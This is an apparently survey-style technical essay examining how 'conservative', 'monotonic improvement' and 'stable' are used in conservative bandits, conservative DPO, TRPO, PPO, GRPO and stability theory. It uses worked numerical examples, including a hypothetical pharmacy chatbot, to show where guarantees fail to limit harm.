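An agent that learns by acting needs a different kind of protection, because it has to try things that may turn out badly. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to test new designs for its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. The paper models this as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options called arms, each of which gives a random reward. The current design is the default arm.

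Let ε be the largest share of revenue that the company can afford to lose. The floor on realized rewards requires, after every round t,

X₁ + … + X_t ≥ (1 − ε) · (D₁ + … + D_t),

where X is the reward that the learner received in a round and D is what the default would have paid. The floor on expected rewards replaces both with their averages:

m₁ + … + m_t ≥ (1 − ε) · t · m₀,

where mᵢ is the expected reward of the arm chosen in round i and m₀ is the default's.

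Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, tracks the difference between the two sides of the second formula as a budget. If the default's average reward is 1 and ε is 0.1, each round with the default adds 0.1. Trying an arm that might give no reward could lower the budget by 0.9, so the learner has to play the default nine times before each such trial. Since the other arms' expected rewards are unknown, the algorithm calculates the budget from lower confidence bounds, and the floor holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise in the rewards.

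A choice can meet the expected floor and still break the realized floor in the first round. Suppose the default and a new arm each independently give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Choosing the new arm meets the expected floor because both arms have the same expected reward. But there is a one in four chance that the new arm gives 0 when the default would have given 1, which breaks the realized floor. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) call the realized version "impossible to achieve" because even the best policy can get low rewards by chance. They instead apply the floor to the expected reward of the policies the algorithm chose, and require it to hold with high probability.

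*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) guarantees with certainty that the actual total reward stays above a floor. The default arm pays a known, constant reward, as a savings account would for an investor, and no other arm can pay less than zero. The algorithm tries another arm only if the total would stay above the floor even if that arm paid nothing. The guarantee would not apply to a default with unpredictable rewards and no known positive minimum.

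All these floors apply to running totals. With ε = 0.1, a learner that has played the default 900 times may choose a worthless arm in each of the next 100 rounds. A stage-wise floor, such as the one in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), requires the expected reward in every round to reach the set share of the default's, so reward from earlier rounds can't offset a later shortfall. This floor still applies only to an expected value, so a single action can turn out badly. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) notes the same about its own per-round limit on costs.

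Other versions are looser. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) lets a user specify a reserve, a fixed amount by which the total may fall short. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) bounds the expected loss relative to the baseline by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. These papers belong to the conservative-learning literature, so a user has to read the constraint to learn how large a loss the method permits.

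A performance floor is also harder to keep when actions change the state. Garcelon and colleagues point out that an action can be harmless for one step but lead to a state from which the agent can't recover, even by returning to the baseline policy.

### Wider than necessary

Statisticians call a 95% confidence interval conservative if it contains the true value more than 95% of the time. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to avoid false claims, but in research on safe learning "conservative" is usually a criticism, because an algorithm that underestimates its budget uses the default more than it needs to.

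*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) measured how much reward loose bounds waste. It compared ordinary UCB, which has no performance floor, with Conservative UCB and a hypothetical version that can check the floor exactly. The version with exact checks lost almost no more reward than ordinary UCB, while Conservative UCB lost much more. In that simulation, nearly all the extra loss came from loose bounds rather than the floor itself. The paper's improved algorithm bounds the total reward from non-default arms directly, instead of deriving the bound from an estimate of the whole reward model. It also looks for other arms that are safe to try before it falls back on the default.

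Bounds can also become loose when many of them must hold at once. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of error equally among the bounds, and calls the result "overly conservative" for a large number of iterations. Dividing a 5% risk among 1,000 bounds leaves 0.005% for each, which raises the margin from 1.64 to 3.89 standard deviations if errors follow a bell curve. If the errors are independent, the total risk is 4.9%, so the extra width is needed. If they all rise and fall together, the total risk is only 0.005% and the margin is more than twice as wide as necessary. In Q-learning, each estimate builds on the last, so some of the width is probably unnecessary.

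Kumar and colleagues use "conservative" as a term of praise in the name of their method, but in the same paper they recommend their second penalty because it is "much less conservative" than the first.

### Cautious training objectives and "conservative DPO"

Sometimes "conservative" means only that a method limits or reduces something. *ROPO* (2024) proposes a "conservative gradient weight" to limit the influence of preference labels that may be wrong. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, adjusts how "conservative" an algorithm is in each state by measuring how much several networks disagree. In one setting, the algorithm subtracts κ times this disagreement from its value estimates. In single runs on two simulated robots, it scored 77.4 and 13.7 with κ = 1, and 82.5 and 58.1 with no subtraction (κ = 0). "Conservatism" here is a parameter to tune for performance, and the paper states that its calibration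 is not a guarantee for each state. By contrast, the name "conservative policy iteration" is backed by a theorem about small changes to a policy.

Conservative DPO, which *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) credits to Mitchell, is a variant of DPO for unreliable labels. The ordinary DPO loss for a pair of responses is −log σ(z), where z measures how far training has raised the preferred response relative to the other. The loss keeps falling as z grows, so training never has a reason to stop. Conservative DPO assumes that a share ε of the labels is the wrong way round, and minimizes

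−(1 − ε) · log σ(z) − ε · log σ(−z).

The loss is lowest at σ(z) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, training moves the model toward 90% confidence in each label and lowers its confidence if it rises above that.

The name does have a bound behind it, since *Provably Robust DPO* shows that this loss is never smaller than the loss derived by treating the labels as noisy. But an upper bound on a training loss doesn't limit harm or how far the model may change. With the common setting β = 0.1, where β is DPO's weight on staying close to the starting model, 90% confidence corresponds to multiplying the odds of the preferred response by about 3.5 billion. Long responses have such tiny probabilities that a factor this large is less dramatic than it sounds, but it is still not a tight limit.

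The method can even move a model away from what people want. Suppose 90% of people prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and a tenth of the labels then get flipped by mistake. The refusal wins 82% of the recorded comparisons. With enough data, ordinary DPO learns a preference of 82%, and conservative DPO learns one of about 76%, because it allows for errors that are already in the data. Robust DPO, as given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it and divides by 1 − 2ε:

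((1 − ε) · L − ε · L_reversed)/(1 − 2ε).

Robust DPO recovers the true 90% if ε is correct. Conservative DPO may still work better on small datasets, where overconfidence in a few labels is the bigger danger. The names don't reliably distinguish the two methods, since *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) calls the conservative formula, with the plus sign, "robust DPO".

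### One chatbot, four kinds of caution

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has two replies to a common question about painkillers. The old one includes a warning, and customers rate it 1 on average. The new one is shorter, leaves out the warning and averages 1.2, but it causes one customer in 200 to take a lethal overdose. Customers rate the replies right after the conversation, so the ratings don't reflect the overdoses.

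- **Low estimates.** The new reply makes up 20% of the records, and the pharmacy uses CQL's second penalty with α = 0.02. The policy with the highest penalized value always gives the new reply. Its estimated rating is 1.12, safely below the true 1.2.
- **A floor.** The pharmacy requires an expected rating of at least 90% of the old reply's in every round. The new reply always meets this.
- **Wide intervals.** With confidence intervals twice as wide as necessary, the chatbot needs about four times as many ratings before it can tell that the new reply is more popular. Then it switches.
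- **Cautious training.** Customers prefer the shorter reply in 90% of comparisons. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.1 aims for 82%, which still favors the new reply.

The chatbot is conservative in all four ways but still kills customers, because these precautions concern only ratings. If the pharmacy subtracted 100 points for each lethal overdose, the new reply's average would be 0.7, which is below the performance floor. The chatbot would still have to learn this from experience, and a short trial could easily include no overdose.

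The precautions can also conflict with one another. Conservative UCB keeps rewards above a floor, but it chooses which arms to try by their upper confidence bounds, which are deliberately optimistic estimates. A low estimate, meanwhile, does not keep performance above a floor. If the rare action in the two-action example were worth 0 instead of 1, CQL would estimate the policy's value at −0.925. This is below the true value of 0.2, as CQL guarantees, but the policy would still do worse than the old one, which earned 0.8.

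Statistical caution can be dangerous when the pharmacy is looking for harm. Suppose it monitors 20 possible side effects and uses the Bonferroni correction to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. A real side effect that shifts the test result by 2.5 standard errors would trigger an alarm 80% of the time if it were the only one tested. With the correction, the chance falls to 38%.

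## How a proof of steady improvement was lost between theory and PPO

The theorem behind conservative policy iteration guarantees that no update lowers the policy's expected return, which researchers call monotonic improvement. TRPO, PPO and GRPO are based on this algorithm, and recent papers still credit TRPO and PPO with its guarantee, but each of the three omits something the proof requires. This matters because PPO and GRPO are among the most common algorithms for training chatbots. Even the original guarantee covers only expected return and doesn't separately limit harm.

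### Conservative policy iteration

The advantage of an action is the extra expected return from taking that action once and then going back to the current policy. With exact advantages, an agent could switch to the best action in each state and be certain to improve. In practice, the estimates contain errors, and a policy that changes a lot also reaches states that the old policy rarely visited. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that small updates help because similar policies visit similar states, so the old policy's estimates predict the new policy's performance well.

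Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, therefore mix the old policy with a candidate π′ that usually picks better actions:

π_new = (1 − α) · π_old + α · π′.

Let A be the candidate's average advantage in the states that the old policy visits, and scale returns so that the highest possible is R. If A is positive, choosing α = (1 − γ) · A/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R), even if the candidate chooses badly in some states. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and A = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the new policy follows the candidate in one decision out of 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

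The proof requires that the learner be able to restart from states drawn from a distribution of its choice, which many real problems don't allow. The gain it guarantees is measured from those starting states. Kakade and Langford note that a policy that does well by this measure may do poorly from the states where the agent actually starts.

### TRPO's bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the theorem from mixtures to any policy that chooses actions at random. They measure the change in each state with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are the same and about 0.01 if a 50–50 choice becomes 57–43. Their bound is

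return(new) ≥ L(new) − C · (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4 · A_max · γ/(1 − γ)².

A_max is the size of the largest advantage. L is the predicted return. It adds the new policy's advantages to the old policy's return, assuming that the new policy visits the same states as the old one.

Maximizing the right-hand side at each update guarantees monotonic improvement, meaning that the true return never falls. The old policy has zero divergence from itself, so its right-hand side equals its true return. The maximization finds a new policy whose right-hand side is at least that high, and the new policy's true return is at least as high as its right-hand side.

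With γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, C is 39,600. At a divergence of 0.01, the bound then permits a loss of 396. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 100, so the bound is vacuous.

A smaller update can make the bound useful, but only slightly. With these numbers, L can rise by at most about 141 times the square root of the divergence. The penalty exceeds any such rise unless the divergence is below about 0.000013. The bound can guarantee a gain of at most about 0.13 per update, at a divergence of about 0.000003.

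### What TRPO runs instead

Schulman and colleagues knew that the proved algorithm would take tiny steps, so their practical algorithm replaces the penalty with a limit on the divergence, which they set to 0.01 in all their experiments. As with SafeOpt, the code and the proof use different constants. The practical algorithm also uses estimated advantages, while the theorem assumes exact ones.

The most important change is that TRPO limits the average divergence over states, because limiting the largest divergence would require a separate constraint for every state. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 equally common dangerous requests 99% of the time. After an update, it behaves the same on 999 of them but refuses the last one only 0.004% of the time. The divergence on that request is about 10, but the average is about 0.01, which is within the limit.

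Schulman and colleagues tested whether this substitution matters, but they could run the version that limits the largest divergence only on cart-pole, a simple balancing task with a six-parameter policy. It learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO. A result from such a small policy is weak evidence that the two limits behave alike in a large network.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later supplied a bound that does use the average divergence, and described the earlier choice of trust region as "heuristically motivated". For an average divergence of δ, the permitted loss is

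√(2δ) · γ · ξ/(1 − γ)²,

where ξ is the size of the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, the bound permits a loss of 1,400. It covers the limit that TRPO uses, but at these settings it still rules nothing out.

Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) point out in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* that the theory also calls for very small steps, while TRPO tries the largest step allowed and shortens it only if a check fails. TRPO starts with the largest step because it approximates the predicted return with a linear function to find each update. A linear function has no peak, so the best point always lies on the edge of the permitted region.

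The original TRPO abstract claims guaranteed improvement for the theoretical procedure but says only that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement" despite its approximations.

### PPO's clipping

TRPO is complicated to run, so Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its limit with a change to the objective. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A now be the action's estimated advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

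min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip moves r to the nearest end of the interval if it falls outside. A common choice is ε = 0.2.

Suppose a response had a probability of 10% before the update and its advantage is positive. Raising the probability to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability to 8% increases the objective, and lowering it further adds nothing. Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability past these limits, but an update can still do so.

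The PPO paper's introduction calls the clipped objective "a pessimistic estimate (i.e., lower bound) of the performance of the policy". Its technical section claims only that the clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped one. Only this weaker claim is true in general, as a small example shows.

A chatbot ends half its conversations at once, for a reward of 0. In the rest, it asks a follow-up question, then gives a good answer (reward 2) half the time and a useless one (reward 0) otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.5. An update raises the share of follow-up questions to 60% but lowers the share of good answers after them to 41%, perhaps because both choices depend on the same parameters. All the ratios lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so clipping has no effect.

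The objective adds 0.10 for the extra follow-up questions and subtracts 0.09 for the worse answers, because it is still calculated as if half of all conversations reach that point. The objective therefore increases, giving a predicted reward of 0.51, but the true expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.6 · 0.41 · 2 = 0.492. This happens even though every ratio stays within the permitted interval.

The evidence for PPO is experimental. Schulman and colleagues tested each version three times on each of seven simulated robot tasks, and scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and the version with neither scored −0.39. Clipping clearly helped at those settings, but the paper contains no theorem that PPO improves with every update.

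### Does clipping keep a policy close to the old one?

PPO's clipping can't reliably keep the new policy close to the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, explain that every ratio of new to old action probabilities equals 1 when an update begins, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping. The size of that step depends on the optimizer and the steepness of the objective. If the step pushes a ratio past the clipping limit in the direction the objective favors, the clipped term has no gradient and so can't pull the policy back.

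The ratio also covers only the action the agent took. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 theorem that the KL divergence in a state can be arbitrarily large even if this ratio stays within its limits. For example, suppose a chatbot refuses a request 50% of the time, gives a safe partial answer 49% of the time and gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. If training samples a refusal and the probability of refusing stays at 50%, the ratio is 1, even if the safe partial answer almost disappears and the harmful one rises to nearly 50%.

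Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme case involving a single data point. Over many samples, keeping every ratio within 20% of 1 would also limit the average change in the policy. But with γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, their bound for this case still permits a loss of 1,980, so even perfect clipping would give no useful guarantee.

Engstrom and colleagues measured what happens in practice by training a simulated humanoid with TRPO, standard PPO and PPO-M, a minimal version of PPO that keeps the clipping but omits extras such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate. The ratios went beyond the clipping limit in all three, including the two that use clipping. However, all three kept the average KL divergence under control at their best settings, which for TRPO included a limit of 0.07. The divergence rose during training with PPO-M, but peaked and then fell with standard PPO. Since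 both use the same clipping, the extras must have changed how far the policy moved.

They also compared rewards on three simulated robots, training at least 80 agents for each figure. TRPO+ is TRPO with PPO's extras, and PPO-NoClip is PPO with the extras but without clipping.

| Algorithm | Clipping | Extras | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
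| PPO-M | Yes | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO-NoClip | No | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | No | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | No | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Adding the extras mattered more than switching between PPO and TRPO. PPO without clipping roughly matched standard PPO on two robots but was clearly worse on Walker. Engstrom and colleagues tuned each version separately, which may explain the apparent conflict with the original PPO paper, where PPO without clipping scored −0.39. The best learning rates without clipping were about five to eight times lower than standard PPO's. Clipping probably restrains updates, but a user can get a similar effect without it by taking smaller steps.

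Xie and colleagues propose replacing the clipped term with

r · A − |A| · (r − 1)²/(2ε).

This objective is highest at r = 1 + ε for a positive advantage and at r = 1 − ε for a negative one. If the policy overshoots, the gradient now pushes it back. The change fixes a defect in clipping but doesn't tighten the bound on lost return.

### Better value estimates

Wang and colleagues doubt that PPO succeeds because it stays close to the old policy. On a simulated hopping robot, standard PPO repeatedly broke its ratio limit. Vanilla policy gradient, a simpler method without clipping, stayed within the limit but performed worse than standard PPO. So did PPO with only one pass over each batch of data.

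They attribute PPO's better results to the value network, which predicts the return from each state. Both algorithms subtract this prediction from the observed return to estimate an action's advantage. In their tests, PPO updated its value network 320 times on each batch, while vanilla policy gradient updated its own once. When they gave vanilla policy gradient 50 or more value updates per batch, it matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on two more complex ones.

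This is good evidence that value estimates matter, but not evidence against small policy updates, because the improved version of vanilla policy gradient still changed its policy only once per batch. PPO also did much better on the two complex robots with larger mini-batches and fewer passes over the data, which both reduce the number of policy updates. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to continuous control tasks like these and don't extend it to language models.

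The same experiments contain a direct counterexample to steady improvement. On two of the robots, PPO's performance dropped after about two million steps.

Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) also focus on value estimates in *Reliable Critics*. They object that the guarantees for conservative policy iteration and TRPO require accurate values for every state and action, which can't be obtained in large problems. The objection is right about TRPO's theorem but overstated for Kakade and Langford's theorem on conservative policy iteration, which requires only the candidate policy's average advantage.

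The paper's own algorithm, Reliable Policy Iteration, has a proof of monotonic improvement, but the proof applies to a lower bound on the policy's return. The return itself could fall from 50 to 40 while the lower bound rises from 30 to 35, and the paper says that policies may get worse for a while. The version for deep networks turns the theorem's constraints into penalties, so there is no proof that the lower bound will hold, although it did in the experiments.

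### GRPO and language models

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped objective but doesn't use a value network. It generates a group of responses to each prompt, scores them, and calculates each advantage as

(score − group average)/(standard deviation of the group).

This is convenient for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check only finished answers. However, the division changes what the objective measures. Suppose the two responses to one prompt score 0.50 and 0.51, and the two responses to another score 0 and 1. Both pairs get advantages of −1 and +1. If an update raises the probability of the better response from 50% to 60% on the first prompt and lowers it from 50% to 41% on the second, GRPO's objective rises, but the average score falls from about 0.50 to 0.46. TRPO's theorem concerns true advantages, so it wouldn't apply to this objective even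 if the updates were small enough.

Papers on language models also replace the maximum divergence with an average, as TRPO does. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound with the largest divergence over all prompts and says that maximizing the bound guarantees improvement at each update. It then limits the average divergence over a batch, "for tractability".

### The inherited claim

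Later papers often repeat the guarantee without its conditions. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) credits TRPO and PPO with an objective that "provides theoretical guarantees for policy improvement". *How to Teach AI to Play Bell Non-Local Games* (2019) describes PPO's goal as estimating a region where one can "safely take reasonable steps". *GPG* (Mao, Dong and Dou, 2025) says that PPO and TRPO optimize policies "with guaranteed monotonic improvement".

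Some papers include the correction but still say that TRPO guarantees improvement. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says TRPO provides "safe improvement steps" that guarantee better performance, and later notes that the algorithm uses the average divergence instead of the largest. Xie and colleagues argue that clipping cannot enforce a trust region, yet their abstract says TRPO is known for "ensuring monotonic policy improvement". A reader who sees only the abstract would conclude that PPO lost a guarantee that TRPO had, but the version of TRPO used in practice had already lost it.

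### Mirror learning

The best defence of PPO's theory is that PPO doesn't need TRPO's bound. *Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022) proves monotonic improvement for any algorithm that maximizes expected advantage minus a "drift" penalty. The drift can't be negative, and both its value and its gradient must be zero at the old policy. PPO's clipping meets these conditions if we treat the amount it removes from the objective as the drift. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) relies on this result to say that PPO has a monotonic improvement guarantee even though clipping doesn't define a formal trust region.

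The proof is by contradiction. If the new policy chose worse actions than the old one in some state, restoring the old behavior there would raise the expected advantage and remove the drift, so the new policy couldn't have been the maximum. The exact maximum is therefore at least as good as the old policy in every state, so its return is never lower.

But this argument requires an algorithm that can change behavior in one state without affecting the others. Without that ability, training can produce results like the chatbot that asked more follow-up questions and gave worse answers. An exact maximizer would have kept the good answers at 50% or more, but a network with shared parameters may be unable to. Real training also doesn't reach the exact maximum, because it takes a limited number of gradient steps and uses estimated advantages.

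The theorem also can't explain why clipping helps. A drift of zero meets all its conditions, so the same guarantee covers exact maximization without clipping. In the original PPO experiments, removing the clipping lowered the score from 0.82 to −0.39. Kuba and colleagues suggest that the success of algorithms like PPO is "a direct consequence of their theoretical properties", but the properties they prove don't distinguish the version with clipping from the one without it.

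They also write that PPO fails to limit its updates, whether measured by ratios or by KL divergence, and cite Engstrom and colleagues among others. Engstrom and colleagues' measurements support the claim about ratios, but they found that PPO kept the average KL divergence under control.

### A theorem as a source of ideas

A theorem can still be useful to a method it doesn't cover. Schulman and colleagues took from TRPO's bound the idea of limiting how far the policy's choices move. The evidence for this design came from their experiments, which compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, an older method with a fixed penalty. TRPO solved all four tasks. The older method did well on the two easier ones but never learned to make the hopping and walking robots move forward.

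The TRPO paper lists in one place how its practical algorithm departs from the theory, including by using an average divergence and ignoring estimation error. Readers can tell from this list that the guarantee applies to the theoretical procedure and that the practical algorithm only "tends to" improve.

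## What "stable" means: sensitivity to data and runs that do not collapse

Researchers often call PPO or GRPO "stable" when a training run keeps improving, even though no theorem guarantees that every update helps. The word has a more precise meaning in learning theory, where an algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes how the trained model performs. Neither property limits harm, and an algorithm can have one without the other.

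### Replacing one training example

Suppose the pharmacy trains a simple classifier on 10,000 labeled questions to predict which ones need a pharmacist. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, ask how much the result could change if one of the training examples were different. They call an algorithm ε-uniformly stable if

E[loss on z after training on S] − E[loss on z after training on S′] ≤ ε

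for every test example z and every pair of datasets S and S′ that differ in at most one example. The average E covers only the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order in which it uses the examples. The limit therefore has to hold even for the strangest dataset and the most sensitive test question.

Uniform stability bounds the expected generalization gap, the difference between a model's average loss on its training examples and on new ones. If both come from the same source, they differ only in whether the model has trained on them. Replacing one training example with another from that source makes the original new to the model and changes the expected loss on it by at most ε, so the expected gap is also at most ε. This gap is an average over random datasets, and an unlucky sample can still produce a larger one. The bound also doesn't cover examples from a different source, such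 as questions about a drug that came out after training.

Hardt and colleagues then calculate ε for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters on one randomly chosen example at a time. If the loss is convex (roughly, it has one valley and no other dips), they prove that

ε ≤ (2L²/n) · (sum of all step sizes),

where n is the number of examples and L limits how fast the loss can change as the parameters move. The loss must also be smooth, and no step may be too large for its curvature.

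The pharmacy's classifier could use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a question's features into a probability. If each question's feature vector has length at most 1, then L is 1 and the theorem allows step sizes up to 8. With steps of 0.01 and one pass through the 10,000 questions, the step sizes add up to 100, so ε is at most 2 · 100/10,000 = 0.02. This bound is useful because it is small compared with 0.69, the loss of a classifier that gives every question a 50% chance.

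We can follow the proof with the same numbers. Two training runs, one on S and one on S′, start from the same parameters and use the differing example once. At that step each run moves by at most 0.01, which adds at most 0.02 to the distance between them. At every other step both runs use the same example, and with a convex loss and small steps that distance can't grow. The runs therefore end at most 0.02 apart, and since L is 1, their losses also differ by at most 0.02.

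After 100 passes the bound is 2, which allows a test loss almost three times that of a classifier that guesses. Collecting more questions doesn't lower the bound if the pharmacy keeps the same step size and number of passes, because the sum of the step sizes then grows as fast as the number of questions.

Neural networks have non-convex losses. Hardt and colleagues prove a bound for this case too, but it requires small, shrinking step sizes and a limited number of steps. Their introduction summarizes the results more broadly, as covering any model that SGD trains "in a reasonable amount of time".

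### Worst-case and average stability

Many training runs add momentum, which means that each update also includes a share of earlier gradients. Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum might speed up training but make models generalize worse. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, prove a reassuring result for smooth convex losses, but for a weaker property called on-average model stability:

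(1/n) · Σ E[‖w(S) − w(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖²] ≤ ε².

Here w(S) is the list of parameters after training on S, S⁽ⁱ⁾ is S with example i replaced by a random new one, and the bars denote distance. The datasets are now random, so rare ones have little effect.

An algorithm can be on-average stable without being uniformly stable. For example, an algorithm might return a good classifier unless its training data contain one particular question, which turns up once in a million, in which case it returns a classifier that is always wrong, at a distance of 1 from the good one. Replacing a random question changes the result at most about twice in a million times, so the algorithm is on-average stable with an ε of about 0.0014. It is not uniformly stable for any small ε, because a single question can make the classifier always wrong. On-average stability bounds the expected gap on random data, but it gives little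 protection against someone who can plant a training example.

The result by Lei and colleagues holds for any fixed momentum parameter m that is at least 0 and less than 1. Compared with plain SGD, momentum can worsen the bound by a factor of order 1/(1 − m)^(3/2), which is about 32 for the common setting of 0.9 and 1,000 for 0.99. They also cite a proof by Attia and Koren that the uniform stability of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a relative of the algorithms they study, can worsen exponentially as training continues. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of stability and different momentum schedules. The 2026 paper specifies the kind of stability it proves in its abstract but not in its title.

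Even perfect uniform stability doesn't make an algorithm useful. Suppose the pharmacy's algorithm ignores its data and always returns a chatbot that tells customers to take two tablets every hour. No change to the data affects the result, so ε is zero. The generalization gap is also zero, because the chatbot is as dangerous on new questions as on old ones. Lei and colleagues split a model's excess loss into the generalization gap and the optimization error, which measures how far training falls short of the best fit to its data. Stability controls only the gap, so they bound the optimization error separately before drawing conclusions about performance.

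### Judging a run by its curves

People who train chatbots usually worry about a more immediate problem, a run that improves for days and then collapses. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives one of the few explicit definitions of stable training: the training reward and benchmark scores improve steadily, and the model's internal state changes smoothly. The paper doesn't specify how steady or how smooth, and papers differ in what they measure.

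The gradient norm is the size of the gradient. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (words or parts of words). A spike score is the share of training steps at which the loss is far above its recent average, for example by several standard deviations.

| Measure | Reassuring sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Small and steady | If every response is wrong, GRPO's advantages are all zero and so is its gradient |
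| Response length | Steady | Every response may be running into the length limit |
| Training reward | Rising | The model may be losing skills that the reward doesn't test |
| Entropy | No sudden change | A model can be just as confident in wrong answers as in right ones |
| Spike score | Near zero | A loss that climbs slowly has no spikes |
| Tolerance of high learning rates | Low final loss at many settings | The method may take smaller steps at the same learning rate |

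The measures can also conflict. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained small Qwen models with GRPO to answer questions using a search engine. Between steps 60 and 120, the reward rose and the gradient norm stayed steady, so the run looked stable by those two measures, but the probability that the model gave to correct responses was falling. Soon afterwards that probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward collapsed. Entropy rose slowly and then surged, while response length hardly changed.

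Deng and colleagues trace the problem to incorrect responses that start with a correct search. By step 140, these made up about 60% of incorrect responses. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it penalized the correct searches along with the wrong answers that followed.

Entropy can fall before a collapse instead of rising. *M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied a method that trains a model without an answer key by rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Entropy dropped early in training. The model solved 61.5% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark before training, 79.2% at its best checkpoint and 47.5% at the end, so reporting only the best checkpoint would show a gain of almost 18 points and omit the final loss of 14. Generating more answers per problem slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

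That reward is also a poor measure of stability in principle. If a model answers "7" to every problem, its answers always agree with each other, so it would earn the full reward at every step and its reward curve would be smooth.

A model can lose skill while its reward curve looks good, even when the reward is based on correct answers. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, study P3O, a method that replaces PPO's fixed clipping limit with one calculated from each batch. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens, and describe P3O's reward as stable. They then tested the model on 15 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, it scored 18.3%, and the untrained model scored 3.3%. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the trained model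 still scored 18.3%, but the untrained one scored 47.1%. P3O's responses reached the token limit in both tests, so their steady length was no evidence that the model had kept its skill. At the higher limit, every trained model in this experiment, including those trained with GRPO, scored below the untrained model on all five benchmarks.

Some papers support a claim of stability with mathematics. In *RPO*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a method that saves time by reusing the beginnings of earlier responses, and claim "strong stability" for it. They base the claim on an inequality in which the variance of the gradient norm is no higher than in ordinary training. But low variance doesn't rule out a collapse. A run with a gradient norm of 1,000 at every step has zero variance, and steps that large could destroy the model. The inequality doesn't imply better results either. When Yi and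 colleagues added RPO to plain GRPO, the average benchmark score fell by 1.6 points for the smaller of two models and 2.0 points for the larger. When they also rewarded shorter correct answers, RPO raised the averages by 3.9 and 4.2 points.

### Stable for how long?

Fakoor and colleagues also tested an extension of P3O that compares the model with two earlier policies instead of one. The extension reached a reward of 0.673 within 16 steps, close to the peaks of 0.694 for P3O and 0.697 for GRPO, but its reward had fallen to 0.012 by step 24. GRPO lasted slightly longer, falling from 0.567 at step 21 to 0.199 at step 23. All three methods would have looked stable in a test that ended at step 16.

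P3O's reward stayed between 0.56 and 0.70 from step 10 to step 36 in that experiment. But when Fakoor and colleagues made the sampling of training responses less random, P3O collapsed too. Another experiment used less precise arithmetic to generate responses faster. GRPO's reward peaked at 0.542 at step 16 and was below 0.1 from step 27, while P3O's stayed above 0.49. This is encouraging, but P3O's log ends at step 35 of a planned 500, before the learning rate peaked.

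Each configuration was run once. A single run without a collapse is weak evidence of stability, because at the usual 95% confidence level it can't rule out that the method collapses in 95% of runs.

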